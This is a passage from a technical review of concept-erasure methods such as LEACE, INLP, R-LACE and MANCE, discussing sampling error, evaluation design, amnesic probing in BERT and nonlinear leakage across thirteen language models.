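The same decline appeared in real activations. Jin and colleagues used LEACE with an adjusted covariance estimate to erase hand-object contact from two sets of activations from V-JEPA2, a video model also of width 1,024. On one data set, the new probe's AUROC fell from 0.876 to 0.647 as the fitting sample grew from 100 to 6,000. On the other, it fell from 0.927 to 0.626 as the sample grew from 100 to 4,000. The true direction is unknown here, so the remaining leakage could have other causes too, but the curves show that much of the leakage at small sample sizes came from estimation error.

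He and colleagues isolated this error differently, using chest X-rays. They wanted to hide whether a patient had a chest tube while keeping the diagnosis of a collapsed lung readable, so they used a variant of LEACE that equalises the means within each diagnosis. Among patients without a collapsed lung, only about 100 fitting images showed a tube, while the activations had 768 dimensions. A linear probe tested on new patients without a collapsed lung reached an AUROC of 0.651. When they refitted the eraser on data that included the test images, still training the probe on separate patients, the score dropped to 0.502. Nearly all of the linear leakage within that group had therefore come from applying the eraser to images outside its fitting sample.

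### A probe at chance on the wrong data

The last column of the illustration's table is 50% at every width because the eraser makes the two class means identical in its fitting sample. By the guardedness theorem, no linear probe trained on that sample can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess, so training leaves the weights at zero and the probe gives every text the same score.

Testing such a probe on new texts doesn't show how much of the concept a better probe could recover. Its weights are still zero, so it performs exactly at chance on any data. Jin and colleagues point out that an AUROC of exactly 0.500 obtained this way is only a check on the algebra, even on a proper test set.

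Researchers testing LEACE and class-mean removal found that the erasure had, in effect, overfitted its training data. Linear probes refitted on that data scored at chance, while probes refitted on a disjoint set from the same distribution scored higher.

He and colleagues measured the difference on photographs of faces, with 85 pairs of attributes and four image models of width 768. Linear probes trained and tested on the eraser's fitting data had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for every pair, in every model and data split. Linear probes trained and tested on photographs of other people averaged 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the model. The excess over 0.5 is small, as expected with roughly 93,000 photographs for fitting each eraser. For an attribute that half the photographs show, their formula gives a rough upper limit of 0.55 at that sample size, so estimation error could account for most of the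 excess.

In their comparison of 13 language models, Avitan and colleagues fitted each eraser on 7,200 training texts and measured leakage on 2,400 held-out texts. They used another 2,400 only to decide when to stop training the probes, and they describe no separate set for training them. If they trained the probes on the same 7,200 texts as the eraser, the scores could miss linear leakage that a probe trained on fresh data would find, and would probably miss more of it in the wider models. The probes were nonlinear, so even then they could detect differences other than those in the means, and the reported leakage would not be zero by construction.

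An eraser can also fail on new data for reasons other than sampling error. Naowarat and colleagues used separate sets for fitting the eraser, training the probe and testing it, and found substantial leakage after applying LEACE to speech representations. They found the same problem when erasing gender and profession from a fine-tuned BERT. For speaker identity, they suspect that the fitting set contained different speakers from the other two sets, a problem that more recordings of the same speakers would not fix.

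### A test on three chat models

The erasure experiment in Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, handles its data correctly but uses very little. The study is mainly about conceptors, soft filters that shrink some directions of the activations without deleting any. The erasure experiment is a side comparison of such a filter with LEACE and INLP in three chat models: Qwen2.5 1.5B (width 1,536), Qwen2.5 7B (width 3,584) and Llama 3.1 8B (width 4,096).

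The concepts are seven traits of a model's answers: sycophancy, hallucination, evil, impoliteness, optimism, apathy and humour. For each trait, the researchers asked the model twenty questions under five pairs of instructions, with one instruction in each pair calling for the trait and the other for its opposite. This gave 200 answers per trait. Each data point is the average of the activations over up to 50 tokens of an answer. In each of five rotations, the researchers used 120 points to fit the eraser, 40 to train a new linear probe and 40 for the final test.

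The table gives averages over the three models and seven traits. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracies on the two classes, so chance is 0.5. Edit size is the average squared change in the activations divided by their average squared distance from their mean.

| Edit | Directions removed | Balanced accuracy | Edit size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.893 | 0 |
| LEACE | 1 | 0.663 | 0.079 |
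| INLP | 1 | 0.829 | 0.079 |
| INLP | 20 | 0.669 | 0.551 |
| Random | 1 | 0.893 | 0.021 |
| Random | 20 | 0.891 | 0.439 |

LEACE lowered accuracy by 23 points with one direction. INLP needed 20 directions and an edit seven times as large for a similar drop. Random directions changed almost nothing. The 95% interval for the difference between LEACE and one random direction runs from −0.247 to −0.214, so the effect is well beyond chance. The conceptor also left accuracy at 0.893, as expected, because shrinking a direction is reversible and a new probe can compensate with larger weights.

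Razdan and Balamurugan matched the random edits to the erasers in rank but not in size, and one random direction moved the activations only about a quarter as much as LEACE. Without the rank-20 control, this mismatch would be a serious gap in the design. In that control, twenty random directions moved the activations more than five times as much as LEACE did but caused a drop of only a quarter of a point. The drop under LEACE therefore came from the direction it removed, not the size of the edit.

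The remaining 16 points above chance are harder to interpret. Every model in the study has far more dimensions than the eraser had fitting examples. At these widths, 4d/n is between 51 and 137, while the true squared distance in the illustration is only 17. An eraser this poorly estimated would do almost nothing there. The actual drop was large, so the classes must be further apart than in the illustration, or differ mainly along a few directions that 120 examples are enough to locate. Still, estimation error could plausibly account for much of the remaining 16 points.

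The effective sample is smaller still, because the researchers split the data by question. The 120 fitting points come from 12 questions, and the probe was trained on four other questions and tested on four more. A trait may look somewhat different in answers to new questions, so the leakage reflects both sampling error and a change of subject matter. When the researchers split by instruction instead, accuracy after LEACE was about the same (0.651). The probe also had only 40 training points, and it might have recovered more of the trait with a larger training set.

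The experiment is good evidence that LEACE removes much of a concept's linear signal on new text, even when fitted on few examples. It provides no evidence about model size, because the published accuracies are averages over the three models. Separate figures for each model would also be hard to interpret, because each eraser was fitted on 120 examples regardless of the model's width.

### What a fair comparison needs

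At a minimum, a comparison between models needs separate texts for fitting the eraser, training the probe and testing the probe. Texts that share a question, an author or a template should all go in the same set. Otherwise, the result will be weak evidence of how well the erasure works on new text.

The fitting sample also has to grow in proportion to the model's width. To match 7,200 texts at width 896, a researcher needs 43,200 at width 5,376. If labelled text is scarce, the researcher can instead use 1,200 texts for the narrow model and 7,200 for the wide one, which makes both erasers equally poor. The probe's training set should grow in the same proportion. Refitting the eraser on increasingly large samples helps show how much leakage comes from sampling error. If leakage keeps falling as the sample grows, at least part of it is sampling error, but any that remains once it levels off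 needs another explanation.

Finally, each model needs its own random edits as a control, matched to the eraser in both rank and size. Rank alone is a poor basis for comparing models, because 20 directions are 2.2% of the space at width 896 and 0.4% at width 5,376. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses random edits of matched size as a control for LEACE in BERT, and measures how much each edit shrinks the distance between paired sentences that differ only in the concept. For negation at layer 11, LEACE shrank the distance by 9.9% and the random edits by 0.1%.

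## Removing a classifier's direction compared with removing an adversarially found one

For a binary concept, removing the mean-difference direction prevents linear probes from detecting the concept. A trained classifier's weights usually point in a different direction, and how much this matters depends on the activations. In GPT-2, removing the mean-difference direction erased gender for linear probes, while removing the classifier's direction had little effect.

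### The GPT-2 experiment

An experiment posted on LessWrong compared the two kinds of direction in the largest GPT-2, using activations recorded between layers 23 and 24 of 48 for sentences about men and sentences about women. The first direction was the weight vector of a linear classifier, which amounts to a single round of INLP. The second came from R-LACE at rank one. Each edit set the coordinate along its direction to the median, and the remaining layers ran as usual.

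Before any edit, a linear classifier labeled about 95% of the sentences correctly. A refitted classifier still scored about 90% after the original classifier's direction was removed, and about 50% after the adversarially found direction was removed. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.6, or an angle of 53 degrees between them.

The author also measured how strongly the model favoured the pronoun that matched the sentence, on a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 is the maximum. Besides flattening each direction, the author tried reversing the coordinate and doubling it.

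| Edit | Pronoun score, classifier's direction | Pronoun score, R-LACE's direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Flatten | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Reverse | 0.68 | −0.29 |
| Double | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Removing R-LACE's direction moved the score almost three times as far as removing the classifier's. But most of the preference remained in both cases, even though linear probes at that layer could no longer detect gender after R-LACE's direction was removed. The later layers are nonlinear, so they may have recovered the gender information.

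The generated text shows the same contrast. In one test, the model continued a prompt that contained an insult about a person called Ezra. The unedited model wrote about a man in all three continuations. It did so in two of three when R-LACE's direction was removed, and in none when that direction was reversed. Removing the classifier's direction left the continuations almost unchanged.

R-LACE's edit also changed continuations of a prompt about unicorns, which had nothing to do with gender, while the classifier's edit left two of the three unchanged. Some of the R-LACE edit's effect was therefore general disturbance. The reversal of the pronoun score is the best evidence that the edit did more than disturb the model generally, since random damage should push the score towards zero and not past it.

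Along the classifier's direction, the two groups separate cleanly but lie close together. Along R-LACE's direction, the activations differ by much more. The post's author concluded that GPT-2 relies on features of large magnitude and makes little use of the "crisp" one that the classifier found. The post is easy to misread because the author had swapped the titles of two plots in an earlier version, and struck-out text from that version remains.

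That may be right, but the experiment did not include random edits of the same size for comparison. Removing a direction along which the activations are large changes them more, and a larger change would disturb the output more regardless of what information it removed.

The author found the same pattern for one other concept, left-wing against right-wing politics, and for GloVe word vectors, which don't come from a transformer. A repeat on GPT-Neo gave a similar result. But R-LACE is less reliable than these repeats suggest. In a follow-up on GPT-J, a larger model from EleutherAI, Fabien, a researcher at SaferAI, reported that repeated runs of R-LACE had given different results.

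In a reply to the post, INLP's first author said the gap had surprised the inventors too. R-LACE began as an attempt to prove INLP optimal, which failed for classification but succeeded for some other objectives. For example, in the R-LACE paper, Ravfogel and colleagues prove that INLP finds the right directions when the aim is to remove as much covariance with the label as possible.

*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* describes INLP and R-LACE as different ways to achieve the same condition, linear guardedness. INLP removes the direction that best predicts the concept, on the assumption that this is also the best direction to remove. That assumption can fail even in two dimensions.

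### A worked example

Suppose each activation has two coordinates. Men and women are equally common, and within each group the coordinates are independent and Gaussian, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.25. The mean difference **D** is (2, 1). The group means differ more on the first coordinate, but the second separates the groups better because it is far less noisy.

1. The best linear classifier has weights **w** = **S**⁻¹**D**, where **S** is the within-class covariance. (The overall covariance in the LEACE formula gives the same direction.) Here **w** = (2/4, 1/0.0625) = (0.5, 16), which points almost straight along the second coordinate.
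2. In units of within-class spread, the squared distance between the groups is 2²/4 + 1²/0.0625 = 17. The classifier is right with probability Φ(√17/2), or 98%.
3. Flattening **w** leaves the perpendicular line, along (16, −0.5). On that line the group means are 1.97 apart and the standard deviation is 2.00, so a refitted classifier is right with probability Φ(0.49), or 69%.
4. Flattening **D** makes the group means coincide, and a refitted classifier gets 50%.

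The next table also shows how well a classifier can predict the concept from each direction alone, and how far the activations move if the edit sets their coordinate along that direction to its overall mean.

| Direction | Accuracy using only this direction | Accuracy after removing it | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's weights, **w** | 98% | 69% | 0.35 |
| Mean difference, **D** | 73% | 50% | 4.46 |

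A classifier's direction is better for telling the groups apart than an adversarially found one, but removing it is a less effective way to erase the concept. The classifier relies mostly on the less noisy second coordinate and gives the first almost no weight, so removing its direction only reduces the difference between the groups in the first coordinate from 2 to 1.97. A later layer that reads the first coordinate could still use that difference, which would explain why GPT-2's pronouns hardly changed.

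The last column shows that mean projection moves the activations almost 13 times as far as one round of INLP, in squared distance, so comparing their effects on a model's output partly means comparing a large edit with a small one. LEACE reduces this problem because it also leaves 50% but with an average squared change of only 1.54.

The first round of INLP removes the whole difference between the class means, **D**, only if **w** is parallel to **D**. Since **w** = **S**⁻¹**D**, this happens exactly when **D** is an eigenvector of the within-class covariance **S**, meaning that multiplying **D** by **S** changes its length but not its direction. The line joining the two means then runs along one of the axes of the class clouds. If the clouds are equally wide in every direction, this is true of any **D**. Whenever **D** is an eigenvector of **S**, LEACE's edit is also an ordinary orthogonal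 projection, so all three methods make the same edit.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues instead explain the gap by noting that the support vector machine doesn't use the points inside each cloud, and the researcher who ran the GPT-2 experiment later called that explanation satisfying. The effect is real, but the example doesn't depend on it. The classifier above takes every point into account and is the best possible one for the whole population, yet its direction is still the wrong one to remove.

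### Counting directions

The gap at rank one is large in every text model with published figures. In the R-LACE paper, Ravfogel and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of Bias in Bios, where always guessing the more common gender scores 53.5%. One round of INLP lowered a linear probe's accuracy from 99.3% to 99.0%, while removing one R-LACE direction lowered it to 52.5%. In the three chat models of the previous section, the gap between one round of INLP and LEACE was about 17 points, which is smaller partly because LEACE was fitted on so few examples.

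INLP can close the gap by running for longer. The table shows how many directions it removed before linear probes came close to the baseline, and how many the other methods removed. Two of the table's sources study grammatical labels in BERT. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used INLP, and *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated part of that work with all three methods.

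| Representation | Concept | Directions, INLP | Directions, other method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | gender | more than 20 | 1 (R-LACE) | Ravfogel and colleagues |
| GloVe | gender | 14 | 1 (mean projection) | Haghighatkhah and colleagues |
| GPT-2, 48 layers | gender | more than 5, judged by the output | 1 (R-LACE) | LessWrong experiment |
| BERT, cut to 300 dimensions | gender | about 100 | 1 (R-LACE) | Ravfogel and colleagues |
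| BERT | 12 coarse part-of-speech tags | 264; 240 | 12 (mean projection, LEACE) | Elazar and colleagues; Dobrzeniecka and colleagues |
| BERT | 45 fine part-of-speech tags | 585; 765 | 45 (mean projection, LEACE) | the same two |
| BERT | 41 dependency labels | 738; 779 | 41 (mean projection, LEACE) | the same two |

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues count one direction per class, although only 40 of the 41 can be independent. Their 779 INLP directions exceed BERT's 768 dimensions, so they can't all be independent either. The number of independent directions in their test activations fell by 629, from 739 to 110. INLP's totals also vary from run to run because its classifiers start from random weights. Removing the same 45 tags took 585 directions in one study and 765 in the other.

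In the R-LACE paper, Ravfogel and colleagues withdrew, for GloVe embeddings, their earlier claim that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions, because removing one direction was enough. Two theoretical results show why many rounds of removing classifier directions are weak evidence about a concept's dimension.

EleutherAI proves that for a binary concept, any linear predictor that beats a constant guess has weights with a positive dot product with the mean difference. Conversely, any direction with a positive dot product becomes a useful predictor with the right scale and offset. Nearly every direction therefore predicts the concept to some degree, half of them with the sign reversed. For example, if two gender groups differ by 1 in their means on each of 100 independent coordinates with standard deviation 1, each coordinate alone predicts gender with 69% accuracy. That gives 100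 mutually orthogonal gender directions, yet removing the single direction (1, 1, …, 1) reduces every linear classifier to chance.

In that example INLP would also succeed in one round, because the coordinates have equal variance. When the variances differ, it can need more. Suppose INLP fits the ideal linear classifier each time. Its first weight vector is **S**⁻¹**D**, the second is a combination of **S**⁻¹**D** and **S**⁻²**D**, and each further round adds one more power of **S**⁻¹. INLP is finished when **D** is a linear combination of the directions it has removed. By a standard result in linear algebra, the number of rounds this takes equals the number of distinct variances among the axes along which the means differ.

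So if the 100 coordinates have 100 different variances, INLP needs 100 rounds, although the leakage may become too small to detect well before the last round. The mean difference is one direction in both cases. The number of rounds INLP needs depends on the variances of the activations, so it doesn't measure how many dimensions the concept needs.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues show that the later rounds of INLP do little specific to the concept. Over 35 rounds on GloVe, the vectors' agreement with human similarity ratings of word pairs in SimLex-999 rose from 0.373 to 0.489, mostly between rounds 8 and 14, when a linear classifier could barely detect gender any more. The improvement came mainly from having fewer dimensions, since one mean projection followed by 34 random projections gave almost the same result, 0.478 on average, and 35 random projections alone gave 0.447.

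Later rounds of INLP reduced profession accuracy on BERT. In the R-LACE paper, accuracy fell from 79.1% to 71.9% after 100 rounds of INLP, but only to 78.9% after removing one R-LACE direction. Rank alone doesn't explain the drop, since R-LACE at rank 100 still left accuracy at 77.3%. The two methods had similar effects on fairness. The difference in profession accuracy between women and men fell from 0.145 to 0.099 with 100 rounds of INLP and to 0.109 with one R-LACE direction. The choice of method therefore matters less for reducing that difference than for learning what the model uses.

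R-LACE has no advantage over the closed-form methods here. When *LEACE* compared the three methods on BERT, only LEACE reached chance accuracy with a small edit. R-LACE came close but took about a hundred times as long.

### Amnesic probing and its revision

The choice of direction matters most when researchers use erasure to find out what a model relies on. In amnesic probing, Elazar and colleagues use INLP to erase a grammatical property from BERT's final activations, then let the last layer predict words as before. Unedited BERT scores 94% because the usual version of the test leaves the word to be predicted visible in the input.

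The control removed the same number of random directions. INLP hurt word prediction more than the control did for four of the six properties. Probes predicted the other two, the beginnings and ends of phrases, with 83% to 85% accuracy, but erasing them slightly improved word prediction. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of erasure.

The larger effects are less certain. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the experiment for three of the properties. The table shows the percentage of words predicted correctly after each edit.

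| Edit | Dependency labels | Fine tags | Coarse tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, original study | 7.1 | 12.3 | 61.9 |
| Random, same number of directions | 12.3 | 56.5 | 89.7 |
| INLP, repeated | 8.7 | 14.6 | 73.0 |
| Random, same number of directions | 4.7 | 4.9 | 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 | 65.4 | 86.9 |
| Random, same number of directions | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 | 71.0 | 90.2 |
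| Random, same number of directions | 93.7 | 94.0 | 94.0 |

In the repeat, removing random directions did more harm than removing INLP's for both dependency labels and fine tags. For fine tags, this overturns the original finding, in which the random control kept 56% accuracy. The new result is unsurprising because the edit deletes most of the space, but for the same reason INLP's result is no longer evidence about the property itself.

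Mean projection and LEACE pass the control for all three properties. The original study, using INLP, estimated that removing dependency labels lowered BERT's performance by 87 points, but the estimate is only 15 points with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. Dependency labels mattered most to BERT under INLP, whereas fine part-of-speech tags matter most under the other two methods, with drops of 29 and 23 points.

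The controls match the number of directions but not the size of the edit. For dependency labels, the edited activations had an average cosine similarity to the originals of 0.83 after mean projection and 0.97 after the random edits. Some of the drop in accuracy could therefore come from moving the activations further. The comparison with LEACE also suggests this. Both methods leave linear probes near the baseline, but mean projection makes a larger edit and lowers accuracy more in every column. LEACE's smaller drops are probably the better estimates, though they come from a single run on one model.

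The choice of method also affects where in the network a property seems to matter. *LEACE* used both INLP and its own method, also called LEACE, to erase part of speech from one BERT layer at a time. INLP had its largest effect on word prediction at layer 6, while the LEACE method had little effect before layer 8 and its largest at layer 11. A researcher using only INLP would have concluded that BERT relies on part of speech mainly in its middle layers.

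### The correlation objection

A more basic criticism, which better directions don't answer, is that all these methods rely on correlations between activations and labels. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) make this criticism in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, using the most favourable setting for a probe. Gender features and profession features occupy separate coordinates of the activations, and the gender features alone separate men from women perfectly. They prove that a gender probe will often use the profession features even though it doesn't need them.

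The proof relies on the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples. A support vector machine maximises this margin, and logistic regression tends towards the same solution on separable data if trained long enough. Suppose profession correlates with gender among the examples nearest the boundary. Giving profession a small weight then moves those examples further away. Examples that were already far away may move closer, but not close enough to reduce the margin. The margin therefore grows, so training leads to a probe that uses profession, even though accuracy was already perfect without it.

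INLP then removes a direction that combines concept and task features, which mixes the two. In Kumar and colleagues' illustration, a profession classifier that had ignored gender starts to depend on it after one projection. Later rounds can't undo the mixing, and enough of them destroy all the information in the activations. In experiments on natural language inference, sentiment and tweets, INLP removed more of the useful features as the correlation between task and concept rose, until the task classifier did no better than chance.

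The paper extends the argument to a different kind of adversarial removal from R-LACE, in which the model learns its main task while an adversary tries to predict the concept. Many projections can keep the adversary's accuracy at 50%, and training may choose one that still contains gender information because it separates professions by a wider margin. R-LACE has no main task to influence its choice of projection, but correlations between concepts still affect both it and mean projection. In the earlier example of nurses and surgeons, mean projection would remove information about profession along with gender.

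INLP's first author accepted in the LessWrong discussion that such cases exist, but maintained that the methods work in practice. He saw no direct connection to the GPT-2 result, since INLP needs many directions even on the data used to fit it. He is right about the lack of a direct connection, because both methods were given the same sentences with the same correlations, and the two-dimensional example has a gap without a second concept.

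The objection still applies to amnesic probing. If erasing part of speech also erases whatever is correlated with it, a drop in word prediction may have little to do with part of speech. Elazar and colleagues anticipated this with a second control. They appended each word's true label to the erased activations and retrained the output layer. If the model had lost only the label, accuracy should recover. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the experiment, accuracy recovered to between 96.6% and 96.8% for all three properties after mean projection or LEACE, but to only 87.1% for dependency labels after INLP.

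These figures overstate the recovery, because adding labels to unedited activations also raises accuracy, to three to four points above the original 94%. Compared with that higher accuracy, mean projection and LEACE come within about two points of full recovery. The control is inconclusive, though, because restoring the true label also restores some of the information correlated with it.

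## What nonlinear classifiers recover after linear erasure, in different models

In the earlier softmax example, women's biographies lay at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and men's at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), in equal numbers. If women's biographies are labeled +1 and men's −1, each label is the product of the two coordinates. LEACE leaves these points unchanged. A linear probe trained in the usual way is then right half the time, while a classifier that multiplies the coordinates is always right, a gap of 50 percentage points between the two adversaries.

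The two coordinates are always equal in the +1 class and always opposite in the −1 class, so their covariance is 1 in the first class and −1 in the second. The difference between the two covariance matrices has two eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues, along the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1). Deleting both directions erases the label, but it also deletes the whole plane. Deleting only (1, 1) doesn't erase the label, because it moves both +1 points to the origin and leaves the −1 points where they are, so a classifier can still tell the classes apart by distance from the origin.

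A better edit deletes the first coordinate and keeps the second, which is 1 or −1 equally often in both classes, so no classifier can use it to predict the label. The same approach works in larger spaces. If the covariance difference has p positive and q negative eigenvalues, deleting every eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue removes p + q dimensions. A well-chosen projection can equalise the covariances by removing only the larger of p and q.

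Equal covariances may not be enough either. If the eight corners of a cube, (±1, ±1, ±1), are labeled by the sign of the product of their three coordinates, the two classes have equal means and equal covariances. They first differ in a third-order moment, the average of that product. With n coordinates, the first difference can be in a moment of order n.

Matching higher moments quickly becomes impractical. Activations of width 896 have 896 means, about 400,000 variances and covariances, and about 120 million third-order moments. Avitan and colleagues stop at the second order because they consider higher-order moments too unstable to estimate from about 7,000 texts.

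### What LEACE leaves in 13 language models

The best evidence on how the gap varies between models comes from Avitan and colleagues, who tested 13 language models, including Mistral 7B. The rest belong to the Qwen2.5, Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families. The researchers erased three concepts from middle-layer activations, each paired with a control concept. They paired gender in Bias in Bios with profession, sycophancy (the tendency to tell people what they want to hear) with answer preference, and whether a response is safe with helpfulness.

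The table gives the leakage of a refitted MLP for 11 of the models, after LEACE alone and after a further edit that deletes the two directions along which the class covariances differ most.

| Model | Sycophancy, LEACE | + covariance edit | Gender, LEACE | + covariance edit | Safety, LEACE | + covariance edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 14.5 | 24.2 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 28.3 | 24.9 | 24.9 | 0.0 |
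| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 31.8 | 24.4 | 20.8 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.0 | 0.0 | 18.3 | 14.2 | 20.5 | 14.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 18.2 | 0.0 | 9.9 | 2.3 | 11.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 17.6 | 0.0 | 16.9 | 7.4 | 21.6 | 21.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.5 | 4.1 | 22.5 | 9.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.0 | 4.0 | 16.1 | 13.9 | 17.6 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 34.5 | 0.0 | 35.0 | 25.5 | 32.7 | 31.1 |
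| Mistral 7B | 36.9 | 0.0 | 31.2 | 27.6 | 31.5 | 30.1 |

After LEACE alone, nonlinear classifiers could still detect sycophancy in nine of the 13 models, so Avitan and colleagues' description of sycophancy as already solved by linear erasure is true of only some linear methods. The covariance edit removed it in all of these models except Gemma 3 27B. INLP left only 0.3 points in the two Llama models and Mistral, where LEACE left 30 to 37.

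A linear edit can hide a concept from a nonlinear probe, since the covariance edit and INLP are both linear maps, but equalising the class means is often not enough. In the Llama models, sycophancy behaves like the label in the four-point example, and what remains after LEACE is mostly a difference in how the classes spread along one or two directions. Gender and safety are harder to hide. Over all 13 models, the covariance edit reduced average leakage only from 20.4 to 14.8 points for gender and from 22.2 to 11.5 for safety.

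Leakage has no consistent relationship with model size. For gender, it rises from 17 to 32 points as Qwen2.5 grows from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, but falls from 18 to 10 between the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2. In Gemma 3, it is about 17 points at 1B and 16 at 27B. The model family matters more. Leakage is 31 to 37 points on every concept in Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, and about 30 on both sycophancy and safety in Llama 3.2 1B. No Qwen or Gemma model in the table averages more than 19 points across the three concepts.

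How much information remains after erasure also depends on the concept, and the concept's effect differs between model families. LEACE left no detectable information about sycophancy in any Qwen model, but it left plenty about gender and safety.

Sampling error may explain some of the leakage, but it does not explain the ranking. Sampling error should be worst in the widest models, yet Gemma 3 27B leaks much less than Llama 3.2 3B. A more serious possibility is that the probe works better on some model families than on others. The researchers trained every probe for at most 200 steps with the same settings, and activations from some families may be harder to learn from in that time.

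The gender result for Gemma 3 12B supports this suspicion. The probe scored exactly at the baseline after LEACE, but 6.7 points above it after the covariance edit. The covariance edit is a function of LEACE's output, so it can't add information about gender. Some gender information must have survived LEACE, and the first probe didn't detect it. Other zeros in the table could have the same cause.

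### Following a nonlinear probe along the data

Avitan and colleagues propose MANCE, an eraser that repeatedly trains a nonlinear probe and moves the activations to make the probe less accurate. Without restrictions, this can produce activations that no real text would produce, which may damage other information. MANCE is based on the hypothesis that natural activations lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, and that edits along the surface do less harm. Avitan and colleagues estimate that this surface has 34 to 53 dimensions on the sycophancy data.

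The full version, MANCE++, has seven steps.

1. Apply LEACE to equalise the class means.
2. Delete the two directions along which the class covariances differ most.
3. Train an MLP to predict the concept from the edited activations.
4. For each activation, find its nearest neighbours among the original, unedited activations, and compute the main directions in which those neighbours vary. These directions approximate the surface at that point.
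5. Compute the gradient of the MLP's output with respect to the activation, which is the direction that changes the prediction fastest. Keep only the part along the directions from step 4, and give more weight to those with more variation.
6. Move the activation along the resulting direction, by at most a tenth of its average distance to its neighbours.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 for 60 rounds, and retrain the MLP every eight rounds.

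Plain MANCE omits the first two steps. The comparison also includes two other nonlinear erasers, IGBP and Obliviator. IGBP repeatedly trains a nonlinear probe and moves activations to its decision boundary. Obliviator, introduced in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026), reduces a general measure of dependence between activations and labels.

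The comparison limits how far control accuracy may fall. It covers 39 settings, each a combination of one model and one concept. Coverage is the number of settings in which a method stays within the limit, and leakage is averaged over only those settings. "At chance" means within half a point of the baseline.

| Eraser | Leakage, 1-point limit | Coverage | Leakage, 3-point limit | Coverage | Settings at chance, 3-point limit |
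|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 38 | 18.6 | 39 | 5 |
| INLP | 14.1 | 38 | 13.8 | 39 | 7 |
| IGBP | 9.5 | 37 | 9.4 | 38 | 4 |
| LEACE + covariance edit | 9.6 | 30 | 8.9 | 38 | 16 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 39 | 4.0 | 39 | 13 |
| MANCE | 5.3 | 35 | 2.0 | 39 | 20 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 33 | 0.0 | 37 | 32 |
| MANCE++ without the surface constraint | 5.7 | 20 | 9.8 | 30 | 11 |

The last row shows why leakage must be read with coverage. When the limit loosens from one point to three, the unconstrained method's average leakage rises from 5.7 to 9.8 points. A looser limit can't increase leakage in any one setting, so the rise comes from the ten harder settings that the average now includes. The effect is even stronger in the paper's experiments on photographs of faces. With strongly correlated control attributes and a one-point limit, Obliviator's average leakage was 0.0, but only two of 40 attributes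 counted towards that average.

The paper's figures for Obliviator's coverage on text are inconsistent. One table shows coverage of 13 of 39 settings with no leakage, while the main comparison shows coverage of all 39 with leakage of 4.0 points. The results for individual settings support the main comparison, since they include gender leakage of 15.8 points in Llama 3.2 3B and 24.6 in Mistral 7B at the three-point limit. The 13 in the first table is probably the number of settings at chance.

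MANCE++ clearly beats the linear methods, but its score of 0.0 somewhat overstates how well it works. For iterative methods, Avitan and colleagues report the round within the limit that brings the probe closest to the baseline, and they choose that round using the test texts. With 2,400 test texts, accuracy can vary by about a point by chance, so picking the best of up to 60 rounds favours scores close to zero. LEACE makes only one edit, so there is only one result to report. This selection effect is still far too small to explain the difference between 18.6 points and zero.

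The evidence for the surface hypothesis is weaker because the unconstrained version, which is supposed to differ from MANCE++ only in the direction of its steps, also uses a different rule for their length. MANCE++ limits how far each activation moves. The unconstrained version multiplies each activation's component along the chosen direction by the same factor, 29.31, so it moves some activations much further than others. Those large moves could explain its poor results. A fair test would use unrestricted directions but keep the limit on distance.

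MANCE++ is also slower than LEACE. Fitting and applying it to one setting took about eight minutes, compared with four seconds for LEACE, and editing new text requires looking up neighbours among the stored activations. MANCE++ is unlikely to be the last improvement on LEACE. d_model, a company that trains AI agents for interpretability research, has announced that language-model agents invented erasers that beat LEACE against nonlinear probes while editing just as precisely.

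### Kernel erasers and Obliviator

An older approach makes linear erasure nonlinear by first computing extra features. In the four-point example, adding the product of the coordinates as a third coordinate turns each point into (x₁, x₂, x₁x₂). The class means become (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1), so LEACE in the new space removes the third coordinate and leaves the first two. A linear probe on the new features then fails, but a nonlinear classifier can multiply the first two coordinates to recover the label.

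Kernel erasers in general have this weakness. A kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two activations and implicitly defines a large set of features. R-LACE and SAL both have kernel versions, which apply linear erasure to those features. As Akbari and colleagues explain, this protects against linear classifiers that use the same features, but not against classifiers that use a different kernel or combine the features nonlinearly. Linear erasure would guarantee full independence only if the features were approximately Gaussian.

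Obliviator instead looks for new activations that are independent of the concept. It measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which for n examples is

HSIC = (1/n²) trace(**KHLH**)

**K** contains the similarity between each pair of activations, **L** contains the similarity between each pair of labels, and **H** subtracts averages. HSIC measures how strongly the two sets of similarities vary together.

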